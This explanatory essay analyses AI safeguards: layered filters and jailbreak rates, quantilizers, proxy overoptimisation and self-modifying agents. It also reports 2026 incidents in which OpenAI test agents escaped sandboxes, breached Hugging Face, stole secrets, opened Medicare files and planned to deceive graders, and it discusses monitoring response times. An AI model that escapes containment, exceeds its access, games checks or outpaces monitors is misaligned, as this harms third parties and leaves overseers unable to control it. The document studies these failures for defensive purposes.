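The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, presents defence in depth as an important way to manage AI risks. It compares layering safeguards to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infection, since each is imperfect but together they reduce the risk substantially. A company might train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it. Some layers lie outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials someone would need for a biological attack. The writers expect layering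 to help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and less with broad social effects.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers given ten attempts got past the safeguards of major models about half the time. The figure covers models released up to July 2025 and attacks by prompt injection, which means giving a model text designed to circumvent its safeguards. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only about 7% per attempt would produce that result. A safeguard can therefore do well in a test that allows one attempt but fail against someone who keeps trying.

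Bengio and colleagues describe the layers as independent, but in their sections on risk management and technical safeguards, they don't measure how often the layers fail together. Outsiders would also struggle to apply the chemical industry's third test, because developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how valuable a layer is.

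Researchers have begun to measure whether some partial safeguards add up to a reliable one. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. One check used 174 rules to look for dangerous patterns in the text of a proposed action, and the others used language models as judges. Yang ran them on 1,119 actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block.

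| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the measured joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. Two judges counted as between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge counted as between 1.8 and 2.1. By the same measure, the boat's three pumps on a shared battery count as just under two independent pumps, and a hundred pumps on that battery would count as no more than two.

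Judges from different companies also tended to miss the same actions, partly because some actions are hard for any judge to assess. Yang's estimates of how much this explains range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. Testing a check alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but every group of three judges had already caught everything those rules caught.

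The rules and the judges missed dangerous actions almost independently, but this may not hold elsewhere. Of the 560 dangerous actions, 473 came from collections that the rules' developers had used to tune or extend the rules. The rules missed 53% of the other 87. On cases from another source, where every check missed most of the dangerous actions, the miss rate for the rules paired with a judge was only about halfway between the rates expected under complete overlap and under independence.

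### Attackers who look for a way through every layer

Yang's test cases were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the safeguards. Critics of the independence calculation object that an intelligent adversary can make otherwise unrelated failures happen at the same time. Someone who knows a weakness in each of three unrelated filters can look for a request that exploits all three, making the attacker the common cause of their failure. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) credits the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini with bringing this argument into security in 2004.

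Suppose three independent filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. A single request gets past all three 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker can see which filter blocked each attempt, and can get past one without losing progress on the others, success takes about ten attempts per filter, or 30 in all. Dung and Mai include deception and collusion in their list of conditions, but their table doesn't account for an adversary who picks whichever combination of weaknesses works. An AI system that can search for gaps in its own constraints could be such an adversary.

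The objection defeats the simple multiplication, but extra layers can still help. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the chance that the same request gets past two safeguards as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The chance of getting past two safeguards is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of getting past each one and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If both chances are 10% and ρ is 0.5, the chance of getting past both is 5.5%. That is much worse than the 1% for independent safeguards, but better than the 10% for one alone. A second safeguard helps whenever it stops any request that the first lets through.

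An attacker also has to get the same request past every layer. Fluent wording may get a request past a filter for strange text, but it doesn't hide the request's meaning from a filter for harmful content. Finding wording that passes both may take many more attempts, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice. If staff have a 1% chance of noticing each attempt, they have about a 10% chance of noticing at least one of 10 attempts, but are almost certain to notice at least one of 1,000. The layers then delay the attacker, which helps only if someone is watching and can respond. An attacker with a private copy of the system can practise on it unnoticed.

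Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older, freely available models, using 100 harmful requests and attacks adapted to each safeguard. Without safeguards, one attack succeeded against the main model 74% of the time. One safeguard, a separate model that checks requests and answers for harmful content, cut this to 3%, and another cut it to 65%. The other five made no detectable difference, so a company with all seven would have depended almost entirely on the checking model. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort, got past that model 19% of the time.

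They also measured whether attackers could obtain the same kinds of harmful answer despite different safeguards. For comparison, they ran one attack twice on the unprotected model, and the results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation that differed reliably from this. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful answers were easier to obtain than others, whatever the safeguard. Attackers could use a different request against each safeguard, so these correlations don't give ρ in the formula, which requires the same request to face both.

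The full stack let through more attacks than expected from separate tests of its layers, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. It also wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60% from the separate tests. Any single layer can block a harmless request, so false refusals tend to accumulate as developers add safeguards. A layer that stops few additional attacks may still make the system much less useful.

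## Do partial safeguards hold when an AI system optimises harder?

The more options an AI system searches through, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that a partial safeguard doesn't cover. Similarly, an attacker who tries often enough can get past a filter that blocks almost everything, but an AI system can find the gap without any attacker. The safeguard delays failure, and the delay is better measured in options searched or decisions made than in hours. A safeguard that holds for 10,000 decisions lasts about 27 years if the system makes one a day, but less than three hours if it makes one a second.

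Developers can rarely state exactly what they want, so they give an AI system a measurable stand-in, called a proxy objective. Optimisation pressure is how hard the system searches for options that score well on that objective. For example, a company that wants accurate answers might train a model to produce answers that raters like. If the model writes two drafts and picks the one raters would prefer, that draft is probably the more accurate one. If it picks from 10,000 drafts, it may choose one that flatters the raters or has mistakes that are unusually hard to spot.

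### Forbidding one bad option at a time

Programmers who see a system heading for a harmful option can forbid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, argued that a strong optimiser will then tend to choose the most similar option that is still allowed. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out people's rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the official list. It then plans to invent a new drug, and later to pay people to administer heroin for it. After each fix, it behaves well until it becomes a little more capable.

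Suppose 1,000 harmful options score higher than the best harmless one, and the system can currently find ten of them. Once programmers have forbidden those ten, it chooses something harmless. If a later version can find 200, it will choose one of the 190 that nobody has forbidden. The list delays failure only until the system can find a harmful option that isn't on it. Nobody knows how much more capability that will take, and the system's good behaviour in the meantime can falsely reassure people.

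The argument depends on three conditions. The system must search for whatever achieves its goal, so that the same search that would lead it to a forbidden option can also lead it to a similar one. The range of options must be too complicated for anyone to list every close substitute. And the system must lack a complete description of what people value. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square works the same way, but nobody can check every alternative in medicine or finance. People do something similar when a law bans a profitable practice and they switch to a near equivalent that barely complies.

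A commenter on the Arbital page agrees that such a system would be unsafe but doubts that sensible developers would build one. He thinks the problem is a reason not to give a system a fixed, explicit goal with a list of exceptions, and that developers will explore other designs. The disagreement is about whether advanced systems of any design will end up choosing the highest-scoring option from a very large range. If they do, a different design may only change what they maximise.

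Arbital recommends a list of permitted kinds of action instead of a list of forbidden ones. An omission from the list then makes the system less useful, not more dangerous. The permitted actions still have to be safe however the system carries them out, which is hard to ensure if the list includes anything as broad as "send an email".

### Choosing at random from the better options

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another way to limit the search, called the quantilizer (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve its objective. It keeps the top-ranked actions whose probabilities add up to q, then picks one of them at random in proportion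 to its original probability. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it approaches a system that always takes the highest-scoring action.

With q at 0.01, the actions it keeps had a total probability of 0.01, and that total must now be 1. Each of them therefore becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. (If an action falls on the boundary, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) In general, if P(a) is the base probability of an action and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

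Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

This holds for every kind of harm, so designers don't need to know in advance which actions are harmful, as they would to write a list of forbidden options. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy that meets this limit for every possible cost. The limit caps each action's probability at P(a)/q, and a strategy scores highest by giving that maximum to the best-ranked actions until the probabilities add up to 1.

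Suppose a person doing a job would cause a disaster in one decision out of a million. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000 per decision. The table shows the maximum chance of at least one disaster after many decisions.

| Number of decisions | Base distribution | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
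| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

After about 10,000 decisions at q = 0.01, the limit is too high to be useful, though the true risk of disaster by then may be far lower. A larger q makes the guarantee last longer, but even a q of 1 leaves the one-in-a-million risk of the base distribution.

The table is also valid only if earlier decisions don't make later ones more dangerous. Whatever the system has done so far, an ordinary action must still have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. This may not be true, because three steps could each be harmless alone but disastrous together, such as copying a password, opening a connection and deleting a log. If we know only how often people take the whole sequence, we can't rule out that choosing each step separately makes it 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely. A sequence that people follow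 one time in a million could then become certain. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

A quantilizer could instead choose a whole sequence of actions at once. This would keep the factor at 100 however long the sequence is, but it would improve much less on ordinary behaviour. If the scores of actions are independent and follow a bell curve, the top 1% of single actions score on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. In the top 1% of sequences of 100 actions, the average action scores only 0.27 standard deviations above the mean.

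The base distribution also has to be safe enough. If ordinary actions often do great harm alongside great good, 100 times the ordinary harm is far too much. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a big heap with one rotten one, but also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour are an obvious source, but they cover what people have done in familiar situations, and developers want advanced AI partly for things people don't know how to do.

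### Objectives that leave something out

A quantilizer limits how strongly a system pursues a flawed objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that pursues such an objective without limit. People care about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means giving up some of another.

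Their example is a website that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. The designers' proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only. Suppose the site starts with plenty of variety and well-being, and that none of the four can fall below zero.

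| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, raising revenue from 1 to 2 lowers variety only from 7 to about 6.8, so people gain overall. Near the end, raising revenue from 7 to 7.07 eliminates all the remaining variety. This final 1% increase in revenue, the proxy, cuts true utility by about 12%, but anyone watching only the proxy would see it rise throughout.

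The loss stops at 14.14 here because variety and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit if the neglected attributes can fall far enough and the available gains in other attributes cannot make up for an unlimited fall in any one. Formally, for any level of utility, the achievable states with at least that utility must form a closed and bounded set. This condition would fail if the site could swap one unit of variety for one unit of revenue indefinitely, because its true utility would then stay the same however far the optimisation went.

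In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive version, people replace the proxy at regular intervals based on the current state of the world. If the website's designers notice that variety has fallen to 1 and start rewarding variety and well-being instead, true utility rises from 16 back towards 20. They show that, in theory, regular updates can leave people better off even if the system behaves as badly as its current proxy allows. As with guards and alarms, however, people need time to respond: they must be able to measure what the old proxy neglected and change the proxy before the damage becomes irreversible.

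Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, strengthen the case against fixed objectives. They consider objectives that judge a system only by its outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and has to reduce outages and pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so its code still passes. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get such a change accepted. Programmers could forbid this trick once they saw it, but they could not list every similar one in advance.

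They calculate how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain if a highly capable system is to pursue it safely. The number of bits is at least

(1/p) × D

Here p is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D depends on how rare safe outcomes are. An objective has to cover roughly 1/p safe outcomes, because any single one may turn out to be impossible.

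The result is sensitive to both D and p. If outcomes count as safe when they score at least 0.5, and a system optimising an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Developers have far more text than that, although collecting the same information through yes-or-no questions would take at least 4 billion answers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, which would make describing a billion of them hopeless. Nobody has measured D or p for a real system. The main proof assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that the number of groups could still be enormous.

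They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, some proxy within that limit, combined with some limited amount of optimisation pressure, will do better than an untrained system, provided that some of the best untrained policies can turn out better than others. The proof shows that a useful amount of pressure exists but doesn't give a developer a way to find it. They leave open whether regular updates would avert catastrophe in their setting.

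A proxy that is nearly right may still fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives 100 points but takes 10,000 steps, an average of 0.01 points per step. If the proxy also gives 5 points for every step on which the system holds resources, the system scores highest by holding them forever and never reaching the goal.

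### When to stop

Developers can try to stop optimising while true performance is still rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when performance starts to fall. They trained reward models, which predict which answers people prefer, and then optimised a language model's answers against them. A larger reward model stood in for people, so they could compare the smaller models' proxy scores with its "true" score.

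They measured pressure by how far the model's answers had moved from those of the original model. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. Here it is called drift, and d is its square root. They optimised in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. The gains in true score, R, followed these curves:

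best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. The α term is the initial gain, and the β term is the loss that grows with optimisation. Setting the derivative of R with respect to d to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at log d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning.

Whatever the constants are, it is cheaper to stop at half the best distance than at twice the best distance.

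| Distance d, compared with the best | Gain kept, best-of-N | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | 85% |
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| One and a half times | 75% | 89% |
| Twice | 0% | 61% |

Developers need α and β to find the peak, and both depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. Gao and colleagues could fit them because they had a stand-in for the true score. A company that measures only the proxy would see it keep improving after the peak. To detect the decline in the true score, the company has to collect new human ratings during training, and those ratings must be accurate enough to show it.

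Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, although a curve with the best-of-N shape fitted about as well.

Karwowski and colleagues showed in 2023 that developers can choose a safe stopping point without seeing the true score if they know how far the proxy objective can differ from the true one. Their method represents each objective as a direction in the space of possible policies. Suppose the two directions are at most 30 degrees apart. As long as the system moves within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction, it moves within 90 degrees of the true one, so true performance doesn't fall. When the system reaches the edge of the space, it has to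 turn to keep raising the proxy. Training should stop if the system would have to move more than 60 degrees away from the proxy's direction. This rule prevents over-optimisation under its assumptions, but it may stop training well before the best point, and developers would need a reliable upper limit on the angle between the two objectives.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the useful amount of drift depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons between answers and a drift of at most K, the average gain in true score is at most

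σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more drift cannot raise this limit, and developers risk exploiting errors in the proxy. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons support a drift of about 7.6 and a million support about 14.5. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit on the gain by only 38%.

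Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with reward models of three sizes and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of people. The highest true score rose roughly as the formula predicts, even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model without noise, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A gain proportional to log M instead of its square root explained 99.0%, so that test barely distinguishes the two. The evidence that more data helps less and less is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train the main model against the proxy, so the rule still needs to be tested on such training, as well as on human preferences.

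### When a limit on drift is not enough

Many developers penalise drift during training, hoping that a model that stays close to the original will stay safe. The formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests why this can work. If a reward model's errors follow a bell curve over the original model's answers, the same mathematics limits how far optimisation can raise the average error. At a drift of 0.08, the average error can rise by at most 0.4 standard deviations.

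Kwa and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the protection can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. Suppose the original model gives a certain useless answer one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. If training makes the model give this answer 1% of the time, the average score rises by 10 points, but the drift is only about 0.08. If a one-in-a-trillion answer is overrated by a million points, giving it 0.1% of the time raises the average by 1,000 points with a drift of about 0.02, while the other 99.9% of answers are no better than before. If larger errors like these always exist, training can raise the proxy score by any amount with arbitrarily little drift, and no fixed penalty prevents this.

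Developers have to know how common extreme errors are, but ordinary testing may never produce an answer that occurs once in a trillion samples. A second reward model helps only if it doesn't overrate the same answers as the first.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise a different problem with the original model. Leading language models start as predictors of human text, and further training penalises drift from those predictions. But a good predictor is uncertain in unfamiliar situations and gives some probability to things a trustworthy person would never do. If the predictor gives a harmful action a one-in-a-million chance, a trained model that is certain to take it adds only about 14 nats to its drift. A limit that allows that much drift over a long task therefore doesn't rule the action out.

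*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a main safeguard because it restricts all of a system's planning, not just the harmful part. It gives more attention to myopic training, in which an action's consequences beyond a short horizon don't affect training. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training could teach it to write easy tests because they help it score well later. With myopic training, the later success brings no reward for the easy tests, so people can judge the tests separately when the agent writes them. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) showed that this approach can prevent such multi-step tricks in language-model agents. It doesn't prevent tricks that earn reward within a single step, or those that the people giving approval fail to notice.

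### Systems that rewrite themselves

A system that can rewrite itself might remove a safeguard, so every rewrite has to preserve it. *Tiling agents* defines tiling agents as those that create similar or better versions of themselves, and examines how the original can trust that later versions will keep its goals.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem for an agent that acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. Suppose this agent could build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check all of the successor's future actions, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will face. It needs a general proof that any action the successor proves safe really is safe, so it has to trust the successor's proof system.

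A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a sound system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. Löb showed that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof in the system, it is true", then it can prove the statement. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. A sound system can still prove that the proofs of a suitable weaker system are reliable.

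If ordinary arithmetic is level 0, level 1 adds the assumption that everything level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same assumption about level 1, and so on. An agent at level 5 can trust a successor at level 4, which can trust one at level 3. After five rewrites the agent is at level 0 and cannot trust any further successor of this kind. Designers could start at level 1,000 to get 1,000 rewrites, but they would have to fix that number at the beginning. An agent that keeps to its rule stops rewriting itself when it runs out of levels, which is not a disaster in itself. The danger is that someone drops the rule so that the system can keep improving.

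In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it received its information. If these results hold, there need not be a fixed limit on the number of rewrites. But probabilistic trust can allow a small risk with each rewrite. If each one has an independent 0.1% chance of losing a safeguard, the safeguard has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

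### Which limits people can calculate

The safeguards differ in whether anyone can work out in advance how much optimisation they will withstand.

| Safeguard | How long it holds | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | About q divided by the base disaster rate, in decisions | Earlier choices don't make ordinary actions more dangerous |
| Trust only in weaker proof systems | One rewrite per level | The agent keeps to its rule |
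| Limit on drift | Average error stays within a known bound | Errors follow a bell curve of known width |
| List of forbidden options | Unknown | – |
| Stopping at the peak | Unknown without a measure of the true score | – |
| Stopping by the angle between objectives | Prevents over-optimisation | Developers know the largest possible angle |
| Regular updates to the proxy | Can keep true utility from collapsing | People see what is being neglected and can correct it in time |
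| Myopic training | Removes the reward for multi-step tricks | The people giving approval judge each step well |

Testing a safeguard under weak optimisation won't reliably show where it stops working. *Embedded Agency* describes four ways a proxy can fail, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. With weak optimisation, a system mostly picks options whose scores are high partly by luck. With more, it may change something that usually accompanies a good result but doesn't cause it, or reach extreme cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. With still more, some part of the system may deliberately exploit the proxy. A developer who has seen only the first kind of failure can't predict the last from it.

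Even a limit that people can calculate depends on accurate figures. The quantilizer's limit of 10,000 decisions assumes a base disaster rate of one in a million. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the guarantee covers only about 1,000 decisions. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the rate is no higher than one in a million, developers would need a record of about 3 million independent decisions by people without a disaster.

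## How much time do present safeguards on AI systems give?

Developers can seldom calculate how much optimisation a safeguard will withstand, so they also watch what their AI systems do and try to stop them before they cause harm. In 2026, OpenAI discovered several times that its agents had bypassed their restrictions. Its records make it possible to compare how long the agents took to do harm with how long the company took to notice and respond.

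### Three days to act, eleven days to notice

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack into software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with no direct internet access. The agents could download software through a package server on OpenAI's research network, and they exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI's August technical report gives the times in UTC.

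| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May, 18.24 | Agents first use the package server to reach outside sites |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the server, and shut it down |
| 6 July, 01.16 | A rebuilt server comes online |
| 8 July, 00.06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
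| 10 July, 09.41 | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04.38 | Agents obtain secret settings from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16.07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 19 July, 12.03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alarm |
| 19 July, 17.37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and obtained Hugging Face's secrets about 76 hours later. The alarm sounded more than eight days after that, and staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alarm, on 19 July. If an alarm had sounded when the agents reached the internet, the same response would have left about 71 hours to spare. With the actual alarm, staff could have responded in time only if a barrier had delayed the agents by another eight and a half days.

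The tool's alarm on 19 July was for unusual requests on OpenAI's own systems, which agents had also attacked, not for the attack on Hugging Face. Before staff stepped in, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a host machine. They solved one of the test's challenges three minutes before staff began stopping the runs.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alarm to similar behaviour in a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the shutdown on 5 July, staff closed the routes they knew about, but this only delayed the agents, which got through the rebuilt server by another route within 47 hours. OpenAI had resumed its hacking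 tests on 7 July.

In another incident, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. A barrier would have had to delay the agent for at least six weeks for OpenAI to discover the attempt before it succeeded. Opening a file takes only a moment, so there was no long attack to interrupt. A permission check that refused the agent access could have prevented the intrusion. Once the agent had opened the files, faster detection could only have let the government respond sooner.

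### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI described a new response procedure on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and what happened before and after. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

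The rule makes pausing the default. On 27 June the staff knew that the activity was real but judged that the test could continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test if the same activity had triggered a top-level alarm, because the breach was real and the alarm would not have been false. Someone might still wrongly call an alarm false on the grounds that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

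OpenAI aims to raise the alarm within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes. A response that meets both targets can take an hour, plus the time needed to shut the activity down. Neither period begins unless the monitoring detects the activity.

In August, OpenAI required monitoring of tests and reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever scores well) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

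The procedure was tested in practice on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But an automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports. OpenAI raised the alarm faster than its target required but took about five times as long as the rule allows to stop the model.

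OpenAI has since made stopping a model less dependent on people and on each training run's own software. In November it described a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It is built into the computers that run the models, so it doesn't rely on each project having a working shutdown. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

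### How to tell whether 30 minutes is short enough

Whether the procedure is fast enough depends on which step of an attack the monitoring detects. The table shows the margin that two response times would have left in the July attack before the agents obtained Hugging Face's secrets. The first is one hour, the most the two targets allow before a pause. The second is the 2 hours 45 minutes that OpenAI needed in September.

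| Step that monitoring picks up | Time left | Margin with a 1-hour response | Margin with September's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | 76 h 32 min | 75 h 32 min | 73 h 47 min |
| Agents find the access tokens | 18 h 57 min | 17 h 57 min | 16 h 12 min |
| Agents build a file to extract the secrets | 1 h 26 min | 26 min | none (1 h 19 min short) |
| Agents upload the file | 3 min | none (57 min short) | none (2 h 42 min short) |

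Responding within an hour would have been more than fast enough if the monitoring had caught the agents reaching the internet, but far too slow if it had caught only the upload. Agents posted credentials from the server on their shared message board 29 minutes after the upload, so even a 30-minute response would have been too late. OpenAI could justify its 30-minute figure only by showing that its monitoring reliably catches the early steps.

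OpenAI offered some evidence of this in October, when it reported replaying the July incident with its new monitoring. According to the Tribune, the monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. The 30 hours appear to run from the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its sandbox and then reached the internet, although other agents had reached an outside website almost two days earlier. Either way, there would have been plenty of time to respond.

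But the replay is weak evidence about the next attack. OpenAI improved its ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the replay tested the monitoring on an attack its designers already knew about. Diario TI's *OpenAI* also notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the result. A better test would use attacks the designers had never seen and measure the full time from the first suspicious act until the model stopped.

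Those attacks should come from the company's most capable models, and the fastest attacks matter more than the average. If half of all attacks take a day and the other half take 20 minutes, the average is about 12 hours, but a response that takes an hour fails half the time. The attacks also need to be timed again for each new model, because a faster or more skilled one may leave staff less time. OpenAI already runs suitable exercises. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. They found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Timing each attack would show how long staff have to respond.

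The staff who respond to alarms need testing as well as the software. The alarm on 19 July sounded at 5.03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and the alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 20 September also came at weekends. A drill on a weekday afternoon would be a poor test of how quickly staff respond at those times. The company could also mix staged breaches with its ordinary alarms, without telling the staff on call, to measure how often they dismiss a real breach as a false alarm. A faster pager wouldn't prevent that mistake.

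The result is reliable only after many trials. If staff stopped all of 100 staged attacks in time, the company could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3%, provided that the trials were independent and resembled real attacks. That would be good enough evidence to run an occasional experiment, but not thousands of training runs a year.

Pausing the model may also not be enough to prevent the harm. In July the agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had paused the agents at that point, the script would have kept running, though without new commands from them. Anyone could still have used the credentials that the agents had copied to public pages. A response therefore has to come before the first step that a pause can't undo, and that step may come well before the worst damage.

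### How long reading a model's reasoning will work

OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This reasoning would have been very informative in the July incident, because OpenAI found that the models wrote openly about trying to deceive the software that graded their answers. A monitor that read such a plan could raise an alarm before the agent carried it out, while one that saw only actions might not be able to raise an alarm until the agent did something harmful.

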